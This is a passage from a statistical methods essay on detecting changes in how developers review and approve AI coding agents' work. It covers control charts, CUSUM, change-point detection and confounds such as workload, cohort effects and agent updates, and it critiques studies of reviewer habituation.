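Simulations have found error rates of this size. *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices* (2023) cites earlier work by Ferrer and Pardo in which the index flagged between 5.0 and 34.3 percent of unchanged people, even with normally distributed scores, when it should have flagged about 5 percent. The paper suggests that internal consistency is at least part of the cause. It recommends a variant, the Hageman–Arrindell index, which also accounts for how reliable the differences are. But the paper's own simulation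 counted changes of 1.65 standard errors in either direction, which chance would produce in about 10 percent of cases, so some of the excess may come from that cut-off.

Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, reports a proposal to allow only test–retest reliability figures from short intervals, but objects that many scales have no such figures. A researcher who plans to follow developers for a year can obtain one by giving them the questionnaire twice, a week or two apart, before the year begins. Blampied also warns that people do better on tests of learning and cognitive performance just by taking them again. Developers could improve on planted tests in the same way, since one who has found a hidden command may look harder for the next.

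The standard error of an approval rate can be calculated from the counts, without looking up a reliability. If the reviewer approves 30 of 100 changes in one period and 37 of 100 in another, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points and the index is only 1.05. She would have to review about 350 changes in each period for a seven-point rise to bring the index above 1.96. This calculation assumes that her decisions are independent, which is often false.

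### Many people, measured repeatedly

Researchers with many participants usually compare averages, and an average can move although nobody has changed:

| Developer | Approval rate in January | Approval rate in June |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | left |
| Ben | 70% | 70% |
| Chloe | 90% | 90% |
| Dev | not yet hired | 95% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **85%** |

An average can also hide changes in individuals. Blampied lists scores from 25 people before and after treatment, on a scale where lower is better and a change of five points counts as reliable. The average fell by only 3.3 points, but nine people reliably improved and three reliably got worse, one of them by 15 points.

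A multilevel growth model deals with both problems by fitting a line to each person and estimating how those lines vary:

Approval rate of person i in month t = (b₀ + u₀ᵢ) + (b₁ + u₁ᵢ) × t + error

Here b₀ is the average starting rate and b₁ is the average change per month. Person i's starting rate differs from the average by u₀ᵢ, and her monthly change differs from the average by u₁ᵢ. For the developers in the table, every slope is zero, and in the model the rise comes from differences in where people start. If, in a larger company, b₁ is 2 points a month and the slopes are normally distributed with an SD of 3 points, about a quarter of the developers are approving less each month while the average goes up.

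Researchers need at least three measurements from many of the participants, because with only two they can't separate a person's slope from error. Most people in the large Claude Code dataset have too few sessions for this. The model estimates each person's slope partly from everyone else's, so a developer with four noisy data points gets a slope close to the average. This makes the estimates more accurate overall but can hide a person who is changing in the opposite direction from most others.

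The riskiest assumption is that the measurements already collected explain who dropped out. The model can handle missing data if that is true, but not if people leave because of what they would have reported next. Suh and colleagues kept 114 of 149 participants for a year. Those who stayed were older and less impulsive, and 47 percent of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 74 percent of those who left. Reassuringly, the two groups had started with similar levels of dependence on AI, but nobody knows whether the 35 who left later became more dependent than those who stayed.

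### Control charts and cumulative sums

A manager who watches the reviewer week by week has a growing series of batches rather than two periods to compare, and after each batch she has to decide whether to investigate. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The manager draws a line at the usual rate, adds limits three standard errors above and below it, and investigates whenever a batch falls outside them.

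For a rate of 30 percent and batches of 50, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 points, so the limits are at 10.6 and 49.4 percent. If nothing changes, a batch has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside them. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a software company, converts this to an average of one false alarm every 370 batches. If the reviewer's true rate rises to 37 percent, a batch has only about a 3.4 percent chance of exceeding the upper limit, so the chart takes 29 batches on average to signal. Exact probabilities for counts out of 50 give an average of 24 batches to signal and one false alarm every 323. At one batch a week, the manager would learn of the change after about half a year.

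A control chart is slow because it judges every batch alone and forgets it. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formula for rises:

New sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + deviation − k)

The deviation is the batch's distance from the usual rate in standard errors. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up in the sum, and in the textbook it is half the shift one wants to catch quickly. For a rise of seven points, or 1.08 standard errors, k is 0.54. Suppose four batches come in at 38, 34, 42 and 36 percent, all well inside the three-sigma limits. Their deviations are 1.23, 0.62, 1.85 and 0.93. Subtracting k from each and adding the results gives a running sum of 0.69, 0.77, 2.08 and then 2.47. The chart signals when the sum passes a threshold h, which documentation from the software maker JMP calls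 the decision interval. A second sum tracks falls in the same way.

The table compares the charts. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation and include false alarms in both directions.

| Chart | Average batches until a false alarm | Average batches to detect the rise to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma, normal approximation | 370 | 29 |
| Three-sigma, exact counts | 323 | 24 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | about 220 | 8 |
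| CUSUM, h = 5 | about 660 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | about 2,000 | 12 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM chart is both faster than the three-sigma chart and less prone to false alarms. The statistics company SAS describes choosing h and k as a search for long runs when nothing has shifted and short runs when something has. In this example the trade-off is favorable, because each extra unit of h adds about two batches of delay but makes false alarms about three times rarer. These numbers depend on tuning the chart to the right shift, so someone first has to choose the smallest change worth acting on. For a jump to 50 percent, both charts signal after about two batches, so the CUSUM chart is no longer faster.

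Averages also make the waiting times look more predictable than they are. In a simulation by SigmaXL, half of the CUSUM runs with no shift had given a false alarm by batch 255. Detection times vary just as much on a three-sigma chart, where about one manager in ten would wait 55 batches or longer for the chart to detect the rise to 37 percent.

### Finding the date of a change

A control chart raises an alarm some time after the change. To find out when the change happened, researchers look back over the whole series for a change point, the estimated moment at which its statistical behaviour shifted. They split the series into segments, measure how badly a constant rate fits each one, and choose the split with the lowest total:

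Total cost = misfit of all segments + β × number of change points

Without the penalty β, the best split would keep gaining change points until every batch had its own segment. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT, a fast way to find the best split. PELT goes through the series from left to right. At each point, it finds the best split so far by trying every remaining earlier point as the most recent change, then discards those that can no longer be the most recent change in any later best split. The most common alternative, binary segmentation, splits the series at the single best point and then repeats this within each half. Killick and colleagues found binary segmentation quicker but substantially less accurate. Speed matters for genomes, but a year of weekly batches has only 52 points, so there is little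 reason to accept the less accurate method.

The choice of penalty matters much more. Suppose the reviewer approves 30 percent over 20 batches and 37 percent over the next 20. If we measure misfit as twice the negative log-likelihood, a common choice, adding a change point in the middle lowers it by 11.0. A widely used penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds log n for each extra parameter, where n is the number of data points. A change point adds two parameters, the date and the new rate. With 40 batches, the penalty is therefore 2 × log 40, or 7.4, which is less than 11.0, so we keep the change point. But if we enter the same data as 2,000 separate decisions, the penalty rises to 2 × log 2,000, or 15.2, and we drop it. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a whole range of penalties.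 We can be more confident in a change that appears across most of that range than in one that appears at a single setting.

For data that are still coming in, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate the probability of each possible run length, meaning the time since the last change. With each new observation, the run either grows by one or restarts from zero. The user has to specify in advance how often to expect changes. Suppose we expect one change per 100 weeks, know that the old approval rate was 30 percent, and consider any new rate equally likely. The reviewer then approves 25 of 50 in one week. The probability of that result is 0.14 percent at the old rate and about 2 percent at an unknown new one, so the probability of a change rises from 1 to 12 percent. If she approves 25 of 50 again the next week, it rises to 89 percent. Had we expected only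 one change per 1,000 weeks, it would be 44 percent after the same two weeks.

The method depends on the user's prior expectations, but a CUSUM user makes a similar judgement, less openly, when choosing h. The output is also easier to use, because a manager learns more from "89 percent likely" than from an alarm. It is less clear how often such probabilities are right. Adams and MacKay tried the method on rock measurements from an oil well, stock returns and coal-mining disasters, and marked historical events on the results for the last two, but they did not score it against known change points.

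### Why interaction data break the textbook thresholds

All the false-alarm rates above assume that each decision is independent of the one before. In practice, an agent may submit ten related changes in a row, and a reviewer who approves the first will probably approve the rest. She may also be tired all afternoon. This autocorrelation means that 50 decisions contain less information than 50 independent ones. If the correlation between successive decisions is r and fades steadily with distance, the true standard error is approximately:

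Textbook standard error × √((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With a correlation of r = 0.3, the reviewer's standard error is 8.8 points instead of 6.5. Three-sigma limits calculated from the 6.5 figure are only 2.2 actual standard errors from the center line, so false alarms come about every 36 batches instead of every 370. A CUSUM chart can do even worse if the correlation carries over from one batch to the next, because it adds up slow wandering just as it would a real shift. The simplest fix is to estimate the standard error from how much whole batches varied during a quiet period, since that variation already includes the correlation's effect.

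Moving windows add autocorrelation because they overlap. In the drone-crew studies, neighbouring entropy values share 119 of their 120 seconds. In *A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition*, van Eijndhoven, Wiltshire and colleagues (2023) studied two four-person teams in a spaceship game, using 42-second windows that moved forward one second at a time. They calculated from the players' heart rates how regularly each team's pattern repeated. In each window, a model learned from the first half and predicted the second. The researchers marked a change wherever the prediction error was two standard deviations from its mean. Like the confidence interval for the drone crews' relaxation times, this threshold comes from the same series it is applied to, so constant upheaval in a team would raise the threshold. Several marks in a row may also be one event, because neighbouring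 windows overlap almost completely.

Researchers can get a better threshold from surrogate data, which are artificial series that keep every feature of the real data except the one being tested. They check how often the artificial series give a result at least as large as the real one. For example, to test whether a photographer and a pilot respond to each other, they can combine the photographer's messages from one crew with the pilot's from another. Both series keep their own rhythm and follow the same mission plan, but the two people cannot be responding to each other. If only 10 of 1,000 mixed crews look as coordinated as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real crew's coordination.

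The test's result depends on how the surrogate data are made. Van Eijndhoven and colleagues resampled the heart-rate values 1,000 times per team and found that most of the real regularity scores lay outside the resulting interval. If they drew single values, as in an ordinary bootstrap, they also destroyed the smoothness that every heartbeat series has, so even four people who weren't working together might have passed the test. For the reviewer, it would be better to shuffle whole days than single decisions, because that preserves patterns within a day, such as her tiredness in the afternoon. But shuffling days still removes patterns that last for weeks, so it cannot distinguish a real shift from the kind of long memory that Gorman and colleagues found in crews' conversations.

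### Many metrics at once

A dashboard might show approval rate, reading time, interruptions and 17 other measures. If each measure has a false alarm every 370 batches on average and they are independent, the dashboard has one about every 19 batches. False alarms also add up across people. A company that charts 1,000 reviewers every week with exact three-sigma limits will investigate about three of them each week even if no one's behavior has changed.

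The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To bring the 20-metric dashboard back to one false alarm in 370 batches, the limits must widen to about 3.8 standard errors. The chart then takes more than 200 batches on average to detect the rise to 37 percent, up from 29. The correction is stricter than necessary if the metrics move together, as approval rate and reading time probably do.

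Researchers who test many differences after a study often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of having any. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.05. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three pass, while Bonferroni would keep only the first. Suh and colleagues used this procedure to check whether a five-week experiment still affected its participants a year later. Participants told to use AI for social and emotional purposes reported more loneliness than the others. The p-value of 0.024 would have been significant if loneliness had been the only thing measured, but it was not significant after the correction.

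Both corrections depend on counting every test the researcher ran. If she tries each of four window lengths with each of three penalties, she has run twelve tests, even if she reports only one p-value.

### Baselines taken too early

Researchers usually take the baseline at the start of a study, when people are learning fastest. Suppose the reviewer approves 25 percent on average in her first weeks, while she learns what the agent can do, and then settles at 30 percent. If the CUSUM chart described above used the early baseline, it would signal after about 16 more batches, even though she has not changed since she settled.

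The usual advice is to take the baseline once learning has levelled off, for example when a line through the last ten batches is nearly flat. Ten batches are a bare minimum, since they leave a standard error of about two points on the baseline. But in the 1993 complacency experiments, people started missing malfunctions after about 20 minutes, so a researcher who waited for their performance to settle would have treated complacency as normal and found no change afterwards. It is safer to keep the early data and measure separately how much performance changed while people were learning and whether it changed again later.

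### When the yardstick changes

A developer rates the statement "I can rely on the agent" four out of five in January and again in July. In January she meant that the agent's code usually ran. By July her trust has grown a great deal, and by the same score she means that she can leave the agent to work overnight.

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way on both occasions, so that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers. Researchers first check whether the same questions still belong together, then whether each question is still as closely tied to the attitude, and then whether people with the same attitude still choose the same point on the scale. Unless all three hold, a difference between averages may come from the questionnaire. A good fit in a single analysis, such as Suh and colleagues report for their motivation scale, doesn't establish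 invariance, because the test has to compare occasions.

Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what people mean by their answers. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) divided it into changes in a person's internal standards, priorities and understanding of the concept being measured. The developer's standards have changed, because she now expects more before she gives a four. If speed once mattered most to her and security does now, her priorities have changed too.

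One remedy is to have people rate the same hypothetical agent on every occasion, such as one that gets nine of ten edits right and never says when it is unsure. If the developer gives that agent a four in January and a three in July, she has become stricter, so her unchanged four for her own agent means she now trusts it more. Another remedy is to ask her in July to rate her January trust again by her current standards. This is easier, but people remember the past badly and tend to assume they have changed in the expected direction.

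Single questions are especially hard to check. Suh and colleagues found that the share of participants who reported a mental-health condition rose from 47.4 to 67.5 percent in about a year. They conclude that the group's mental health worsened, and it may have. But people may also have become more willing to describe themselves that way, and one yes-or-no question can't distinguish between these explanations.

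Behavioural records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to interpret a question. But what they measure can still change, as it did when the new default in Claude Code changed what counts as an approval.

### Did it jump or drift?

Most of these methods assume a particular kind of change. PELT, as used above, and the method of Adams and MacKay detect abrupt changes between stable periods, while a simple growth model fits a steady slope. If the change is gradual, PELT will report either no change or a series of sudden changes on dates when nothing in particular happened. A growth model fitted to data with a sudden jump will show a slope that starts long before the jump.

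CUSUM charts detect both kinds of change fairly well, but they don't show which kind has occurred. If the reviewer's approval rate rises by half a point per batch, the chart with h = 5 signals around batch 18, when the rate has reached 39 percent.

The data often can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual, either. Suppose the rate in the 40 batches really did jump from 30 to 37 percent in the middle. The change point lowers the misfit by 11.0, and a straight line through the same data lowers it by 8.3. But the line needs only one extra parameter, the slope, while the change point needs two. After the BIC penalty, the net improvement is 4.6 for the line and 3.6 for the change point, so selecting by BIC would give the wrong description. Forty weeks of data can thus be enough to establish that the reviewer changed, but not whether it happened in one week or over nine months. Anyone who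 reports a change point should therefore also report how well a straight line fits, especially when linking the date to a software release.

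## Did the people change, or the system, the task or the user base?

Statistical tests can establish that a reviewer's approval rate rose, but not why. She may be reading less carefully, the agent may be writing better code, or she may have too many requests to read any of them properly. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of people who review code from AI agents. They followed the same reviewers for months and used four controls, but still could not determine the cause.

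### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project. Yu and colleagues used projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, and kept the 400 people who had reviewed agents' code at least ten times, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The researchers compared the early and late halves of each person's reviews, and also sorted all reviews into ten groups (deciles), from people's first reviews to their latest.

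| Measure | Early | Late | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and tenth decile |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and tenth decile |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

Chance alone would very rarely produce a rise this large between the halves (p < 0.000001), and the rise is about the same if every reviewer counts equally. But we can't tell which reviewers changed, because the typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, eight or nine in each half. With so few, chance alone would give the change from one half to the other a standard deviation of about 23 points across reviewers, and the actual figure was 25.

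The larger rise, from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues' description fits two ways of sorting reviews into deciles. They may have sorted reviews by how many the person had already written, in which case the tenth decile contains only the heaviest reviewers, since someone who wrote 17 reviews has no fiftieth review to include. Or they may have sorted by position within each person's own history, in which case everyone contributes to every decile. The comparison between halves is therefore safer.

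Even that comparison has a problem, because the approval rate is a share of reviews rather than of pull requests. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a pull request twice and then approve it, which counts as three reviews and one approval. If every pull request ended with one approval, a rise in the approval rate from 30.1 to 36.8 percent would mean an average of 2.7 reviews per pull request instead of 3.3, and no more code would be accepted.

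Splitting the reviews in half can also create a rise by itself. When the midpoint falls between a comment and the approval that follows it, the comment counts as early and the approval as late. If this happened to half of the 400 reviewers, the late half would have about 200 more approvals than the early half, which is 3.5 points, or half of the reported rise. Keeping only one review per pull request would prevent this, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing so.

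### Habituation, justified trust and workload

Habituation would mean that each acceptable pull request made reviewers read the next one a little less carefully. The fall in comments fits this explanation. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review on average, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. Across reviewers, the correlation between the change in approval and the change in comments was −0.556. Yu and colleagues argue that people with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they favour habituation under a growing workload.

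But reviewers may have had good reasons to approve more. Yu and colleagues concede that all four agents they analysed individually were updated during 2025 and that they have no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have been writing better code. Reviewers may also have learned to get better code from the same agent. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the only human who examines an agent's pull request is sometimes the person who gave the agent the task. That person can learn which tasks to assign and how to describe them. As she became more skilled, her approval rate would rise, and she would write fewer comments because the code had fewer faults. She might even be right to read less, if careful checking now takes more time than it saves by catching the rare mistake.

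A heavier workload could produce the same numbers even if no one's attitude changed. The time to review more than tripled, as one would expect if requests were piling up. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers of AI-authored pull requests reported more pressure from review volume, and 25.9 percent called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

The best evidence for the workload explanation comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests there more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments per month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment, as we would expect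 if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over twice as much work.

Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how long reviews took and whether reviewers approved. This is weak evidence against the workload explanation, because a request can wait a long time for many reasons. The number of requests waiting for each reviewer would be a better measure of workload.

### Why the fall in comments does not settle the matter

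The drop in comments may simply reflect the rise in approvals. Suppose that throughout the period, approvals have no inline comments and all other reviews average 1.4. When approvals rise from 27.9 to 42.4 percent of reviews, the overall average falls from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review. The reported average fell to 0.79, so nearly all of the decline could occur even if reviewers remained just as thorough when they found something wrong.

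The correlation of −0.556 has the same weakness. If an agent's code improves for only some reviewers, only those reviewers will approve more and comment less. Comparing comments only among reviews that did not end in approval would be more informative. If those comments also became shorter or rarer, better code would be a less convincing explanation.

The waiting times also don't show how long anyone spent reading, because the dataset records only when a pull request opened and when the review arrived. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers left requests waiting for longer and then read them faster, which is possible but can't be confirmed from this dataset.

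### Testing the four controls

Yu and colleagues found almost no trend in the size of agents' pull requests (a correlation of 0.02 with time), so smaller, easier-to-approve changes do not explain the rise. The difficulty or quality of the changes could still have shifted. For example, forty lines that update a version number are easier to judge than forty lines that handle passwords.

The comparison with human-written code also rules out reviewers having become more lenient about everything, which should have raised approval rates for both agents' and human code. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7 percent for agents' code and 37.8 percent for human code. The agents' rate rose to 41.7 percent by July, while the human rate fell to 29.1 percent by June. The human rate was lower still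 in July, at 22.2 percent, but that figure rests on only 207 reviews.

However, this comparison is between months and does not track individual reviewers. Only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human code also reviewed agents' code, and only 26 reviewers had enough data in both periods to measure how each one changed. Getting used to agents would also not make people stricter with colleagues, so the fall in the human rate needs another explanation.

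Developers may have handed their easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones, which could explain the reported approval rates even if reviewers didn't change. Suppose reviewers always approve 50 percent of easy changes and 20 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy changes rises from 36 to 72 percent among agents' pull requests and falls from 59 to 30 percent among humans' pull requests, the resulting approval rates are within about a tenth of a percentage point of the reported figures.

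Later data also suggest that people now comment less on code of every kind. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared open-source AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the same kind of projects up to June 2026. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code with traces of AI use and to 46 percent for code without them. A decline in both groups fits workload better than habituation to agents, but some of the code without traces was probably AI-written too, which weakens the comparison.

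To separate experience from calendar time, Yu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the reviewer had written so far. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for date, and the experience coefficient was positive for 65 percent of reviewers. They conclude that experience drives the trend.

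A regression can hardly separate experience from the passage of time for one person with 17 reviews, because both rise together. If they are correlated at 0.9, the standard error of the experience coefficient is 2.3 times what it would be without the correlation. Averaging over 343 people reduces this noise, but not a bias that they share. Suppose a reviewer handles one pull request a day, comments on it in the morning and approves it in the afternoon. A linear regression of approval on both variables would give a coefficient of +1 per review and −2 per day, the same signs as in the study, even though she treats every pull request alike.

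The last control uses the 108 people who reviewed more than one agent. Among the 75 reviewer-agent pairs with at least five reviews, approval rose by 9.4 points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but only ten pairs involved Cursor. The similar rises for the other three make it less likely that an update to one agent explains the whole increase, but several agents may still have improved in the same months, as one would expect from competing products.

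The results are also less consistent across agents in the larger sample. Among all repeat reviewers, approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only the Copilot interval excludes zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this control is underpowered because at most one or two reviewers are available for a direct comparison.

### Experience, date and start date

More reviews per person would make the regression less noisy, but one problem would remain:

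Experience = date − start date

Suppose three groups of reviewers start in successive months and have these approval rates:

| Started in | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 32% | 34% | 36% |
| February | – | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| March | – | – | 30% | 32% |

It looks as if each month of experience adds two points. But other explanations produce exactly the same table:

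| Explanation | Per month of experience | Per calendar month | Per month of later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers become more lenient | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents improve, and newcomers are stricter | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Some of each | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the second explanation, nobody's standards change. The agents' code improves enough each month to add two points to everyone's approval rate, but each new group is two points stricter than the one before it, which could happen if enthusiasts started first and sceptics joined later. Because all the explanations fit the data perfectly, collecting more reviews would not help to choose between them.

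If researchers study only the January group, everyone has the same start date, so experience and calendar time rise together. Researchers then cannot identify the effect of time since the start if there is also a trend over calendar time, as *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) notes.

Demographers have the same difficulty with age, year and year of birth. According to *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023), researchers can separate the three effects except for their straight-line parts. For example, if every group's approval jumped in March, we would look for a cause in March. If every group's approval rose steeply over its first ten reviews and then levelled off, we would suspect experience. But slow habituation and steady improvement in agents could both look like straight lines, which would make them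 hard to tell apart.

Researchers can narrow the range with assumptions. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes the direction of each trend, for example that exclusion increases with age and declines over calendar time, and calculates the largest and smallest slopes that fit. For the reviewers in the table, if we assume that neither experience nor calendar time lowers approval, experience adds between 0 and 2 points a month. If we also assume that each new group is at most half a point stricter than the last, the range shrinks to between 1.5 and 2 points. This narrower range depends on the assumption about new groups, which one could check by giving all newcomers the same ten pull requests on their first day.

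Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, studied surveys in which being interviewed changes people's later answers. The US Current Population Survey interviews households for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews them for four more. With such gaps and continuous recruitment, researchers can tell an effect that accumulates with each interview from one that accumulates with each month, which they can't do when interviews are equally spaced.

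A two-month break would separate a reviewer's number of reviews from the time since their first one. But reviewers choose their own breaks, and one may stop because the agent's code was bad. A schedule set in advance, as in the survey, avoids this problem.

### Who left and who joined

AIDev contains reviews from 2,494 people, of whom only 400 reached the ten reviews the study required. Yu and colleagues followed the same people over time, so the late reviews came from the same group as the early ones. But the ten-review minimum excluded anyone who gave up after reviewing agents' code a few times.

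Such dropout can raise the average among those who stay. Suppose half of all reviewers become 7 points more approving and half become 7 points less approving, so the average does not change. If half of those who became less approving stop before their tenth review, the average among the remaining reviewers rises by 2.3 points. To find out whether this happened, the study would have to compare the first few reviews of people who stayed with those of people who left.

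Newcomers cause problems mainly for monthly averages. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li and Zhang, 2025) described an early edition of the AIDev dataset, which covered 47,000 developers and 456,000 pull requests. The later edition in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), with data up to 1 August 2025, covers 72,189 developers and 932,791 pull requests. Some of this growth may come from broader data collection. Still, if the number of users grows by half within months, a monthly average includes many people in their first weeks, which makes it a poor measure of how individuals change.

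Limiting the analysis to a constant group shows how much of a trend comes from changes in who or what is being measured, which can be a lot or a little. Bodkin and colleagues looked at accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests with automated tools. In early 2024, humans reviewed about half of these pull requests. The share later dropped below 30 percent across all projects, but in projects that were active throughout, the median quarterly share was 40 percent. Some of the apparent decline in review therefore came from a change in which projects were active.

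At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests per active developer grew by a factor of 2.09 overall, but by a factor of 2.3 among the 246 developers who were active throughout, so changes in staff hid part of the rise. In both cases, the constant group shows what happened to those who stayed, but understanding the whole user base also requires finding out why the others left.

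### Designs that could separate the causes

#### Staggered starts and a comparison group

If people start using a system at different times, and some never start, researchers can subtract the change that would have happened anyway:

Effect = change among users − change among non-users over the same months

Suppose reviewers approve 30 percent of a standard set of changes before they start working with an agent and 38 percent afterward, while colleagues without the agent go from 30 to 33 percent over the same period. The estimated effect of working with the agent is five percentage points. This difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

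He and colleagues applied the design to developers' output, following 451 developers who adopted AI tools at different times and 113 who never did, between January 2024 and April 2026. In their simplest model, adoption raised the number of pull requests a developer submitted per month by about 42 percent. The estimate fell to about 22 percent when they compared people only within the same calendar month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level.

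The stricter methods avoid what *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls forbidden comparisons, in which people who have just adopted a tool are compared with earlier adopters. Suppose an early adopter's output is still growing by five pull requests a month when her colleague adopts the tool, and his output then grows by the same amount. Comparing the two would suggest that the tool did nothing for him. He et al. reply that the stricter methods probably understate an effect that keeps growing with use, because they treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as a calendar effect rather than an effect of the tool. Either way, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

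Borusyak and colleagues also show that without people who never start using the system, researchers cannot determine how the effect develops from a model that allows effects both before and after the start. Such people are hard to find. Of the 113 supposed non-users, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. The problem would be worse in a study of reviewing. By the end, about 90 percent of the company's pull requests had this label, so even someone who never used an AI tool would mostly have been reviewing AI-authored code.

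#### Before and after an update

An interrupted time series analysis estimates the trend before an event, extends it, and checks whether later data depart from it. If approval has been rising by half a point a week and jumps by six points on the day of an update, slow habituation is an unlikely cause. Better code could explain the jump, but so could the announcement, since the drone crews behaved differently when they merely believed their pilot was software.

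He and colleagues tried this with three model releases and found that it did not work. Output appeared to fall after the first two releases and to rise by 85 percent after the third, which they considered implausible. They then tested a made-up release in August 2025 and found an effect about as large as those of the first two real ones. AI use at the company was rising steeply throughout, and people took up each new model over several months, so there was no sharp event to measure.

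The fake release is a good check for any study of this kind. The design needs an update that reaches everyone at once, daily or weekly data, and preferably a second group that gets the update later. The update must also leave the measure itself unchanged, which rules out the new permission default in Claude Code.

#### A frozen version and old cases

Researchers can also keep the system the same and see whether people still change. The 1993 complacency experiments did this for some participants. A company could keep some volunteers on one version of an agent for three months. This would rule out updates as a cause, but not changes in the tasks. Few developers would want to use an outdated agent for long.

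Old cases can be replayed without anyone having to use an old version. For example, experienced reviewers in July could judge a mix of agents' pull requests from January and July without knowing the dates. They should get pull requests that other people reviewed, so that they can't remember their own verdicts. If they approve January's code at the same rate as reviewers did in January, and July's code more often, the code has improved. If they approve both more often than the January rate, the people have changed, or they are busier.

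Two additions would help distinguish habituation from workload. Some reviewers could do the test with an empty queue, and others could do it after a month without reviewing any agents' code, since people usually respond more strongly again after a break from something they had got used to.

| Explanation | January's code, judged in July | With an empty queue | After a month away |
|---|---|---|---|
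| Habituation | Approved more often than in January | Still approved more often | Approved less often again |
| Better code, same standards | Approved as often as in January | No change | No change |
| Workload | Approved more often if reviewers are busy | Approved as often as in January | Depends on the queue they return to |

Justified trust would make the first result harder to interpret. A reviewer who has good reason to check a better agent less may also miss faults in January's code, because she doesn't know that an older version wrote it. The replay would show that she had changed, but to decide whether she now checks too little, researchers would need to know how reliable the current agent is. They would also have to allow for people being more careful in a test than on a normal working day, for instance by mixing the old pull requests into ordinary work.

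## Does the change matter?

Suppose a company has ruled out better code and heavier workloads as explanations, and concludes that its reviewers read less carefully than they did in January. It still has to decide whether the change matters enough to act on, and statistical significance is not enough to decide that. With enough reviews, a rise of half a percentage point in the approval rate is statistically significant. A collapse in reviewers' ability to spot rare dangerous commands, however, may barely change the approval rate.

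Researchers first need to know how large a change would be worth acting on. They can then connect behaviour with its consequences by comparing outcomes such as crashes, by inserting known failures and counting how many people catch them, or by switching the system off and seeing what people can still do alone.

### The smallest change worth acting on

A fall in the share of failures that people catch has a price:

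Extra loss = dangerous requests × fall in catch rate × harm per missed request

Suppose a company's developers get 100,000 approval requests a month from their coding agents, and ten of these would do real damage. Each harmful request the developers miss costs $2,000 on average, mostly in time spent restoring files. If the share they catch falls from 17 to 5 percent, the extra loss is 10 × 0.12 × $2,000, or $2,400 a month.

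Suppose the developers could get back to their old catch rate by spending three more seconds on every request. That would take about 83 hours a month, which costs $7,500 at $90 an hour. The company would therefore lose more by restoring the old habit than by living with the new one. The break-even point is:

Smallest fall worth acting on = cost of restoring the checks / (dangerous requests × harm per missed request)

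Here it is $7,500 / $20,000, or 37.5 percentage points. Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Harm per missed request | Remedy | Monthly cost | Smallest fall worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Three more seconds on every request | $7,500 | 37.5 points |
| $20,000 | Three more seconds on every request | $7,500 | 3.8 points |
| $2,000 | Three more seconds on the riskiest 5% of requests | $375 | 1.9 points |

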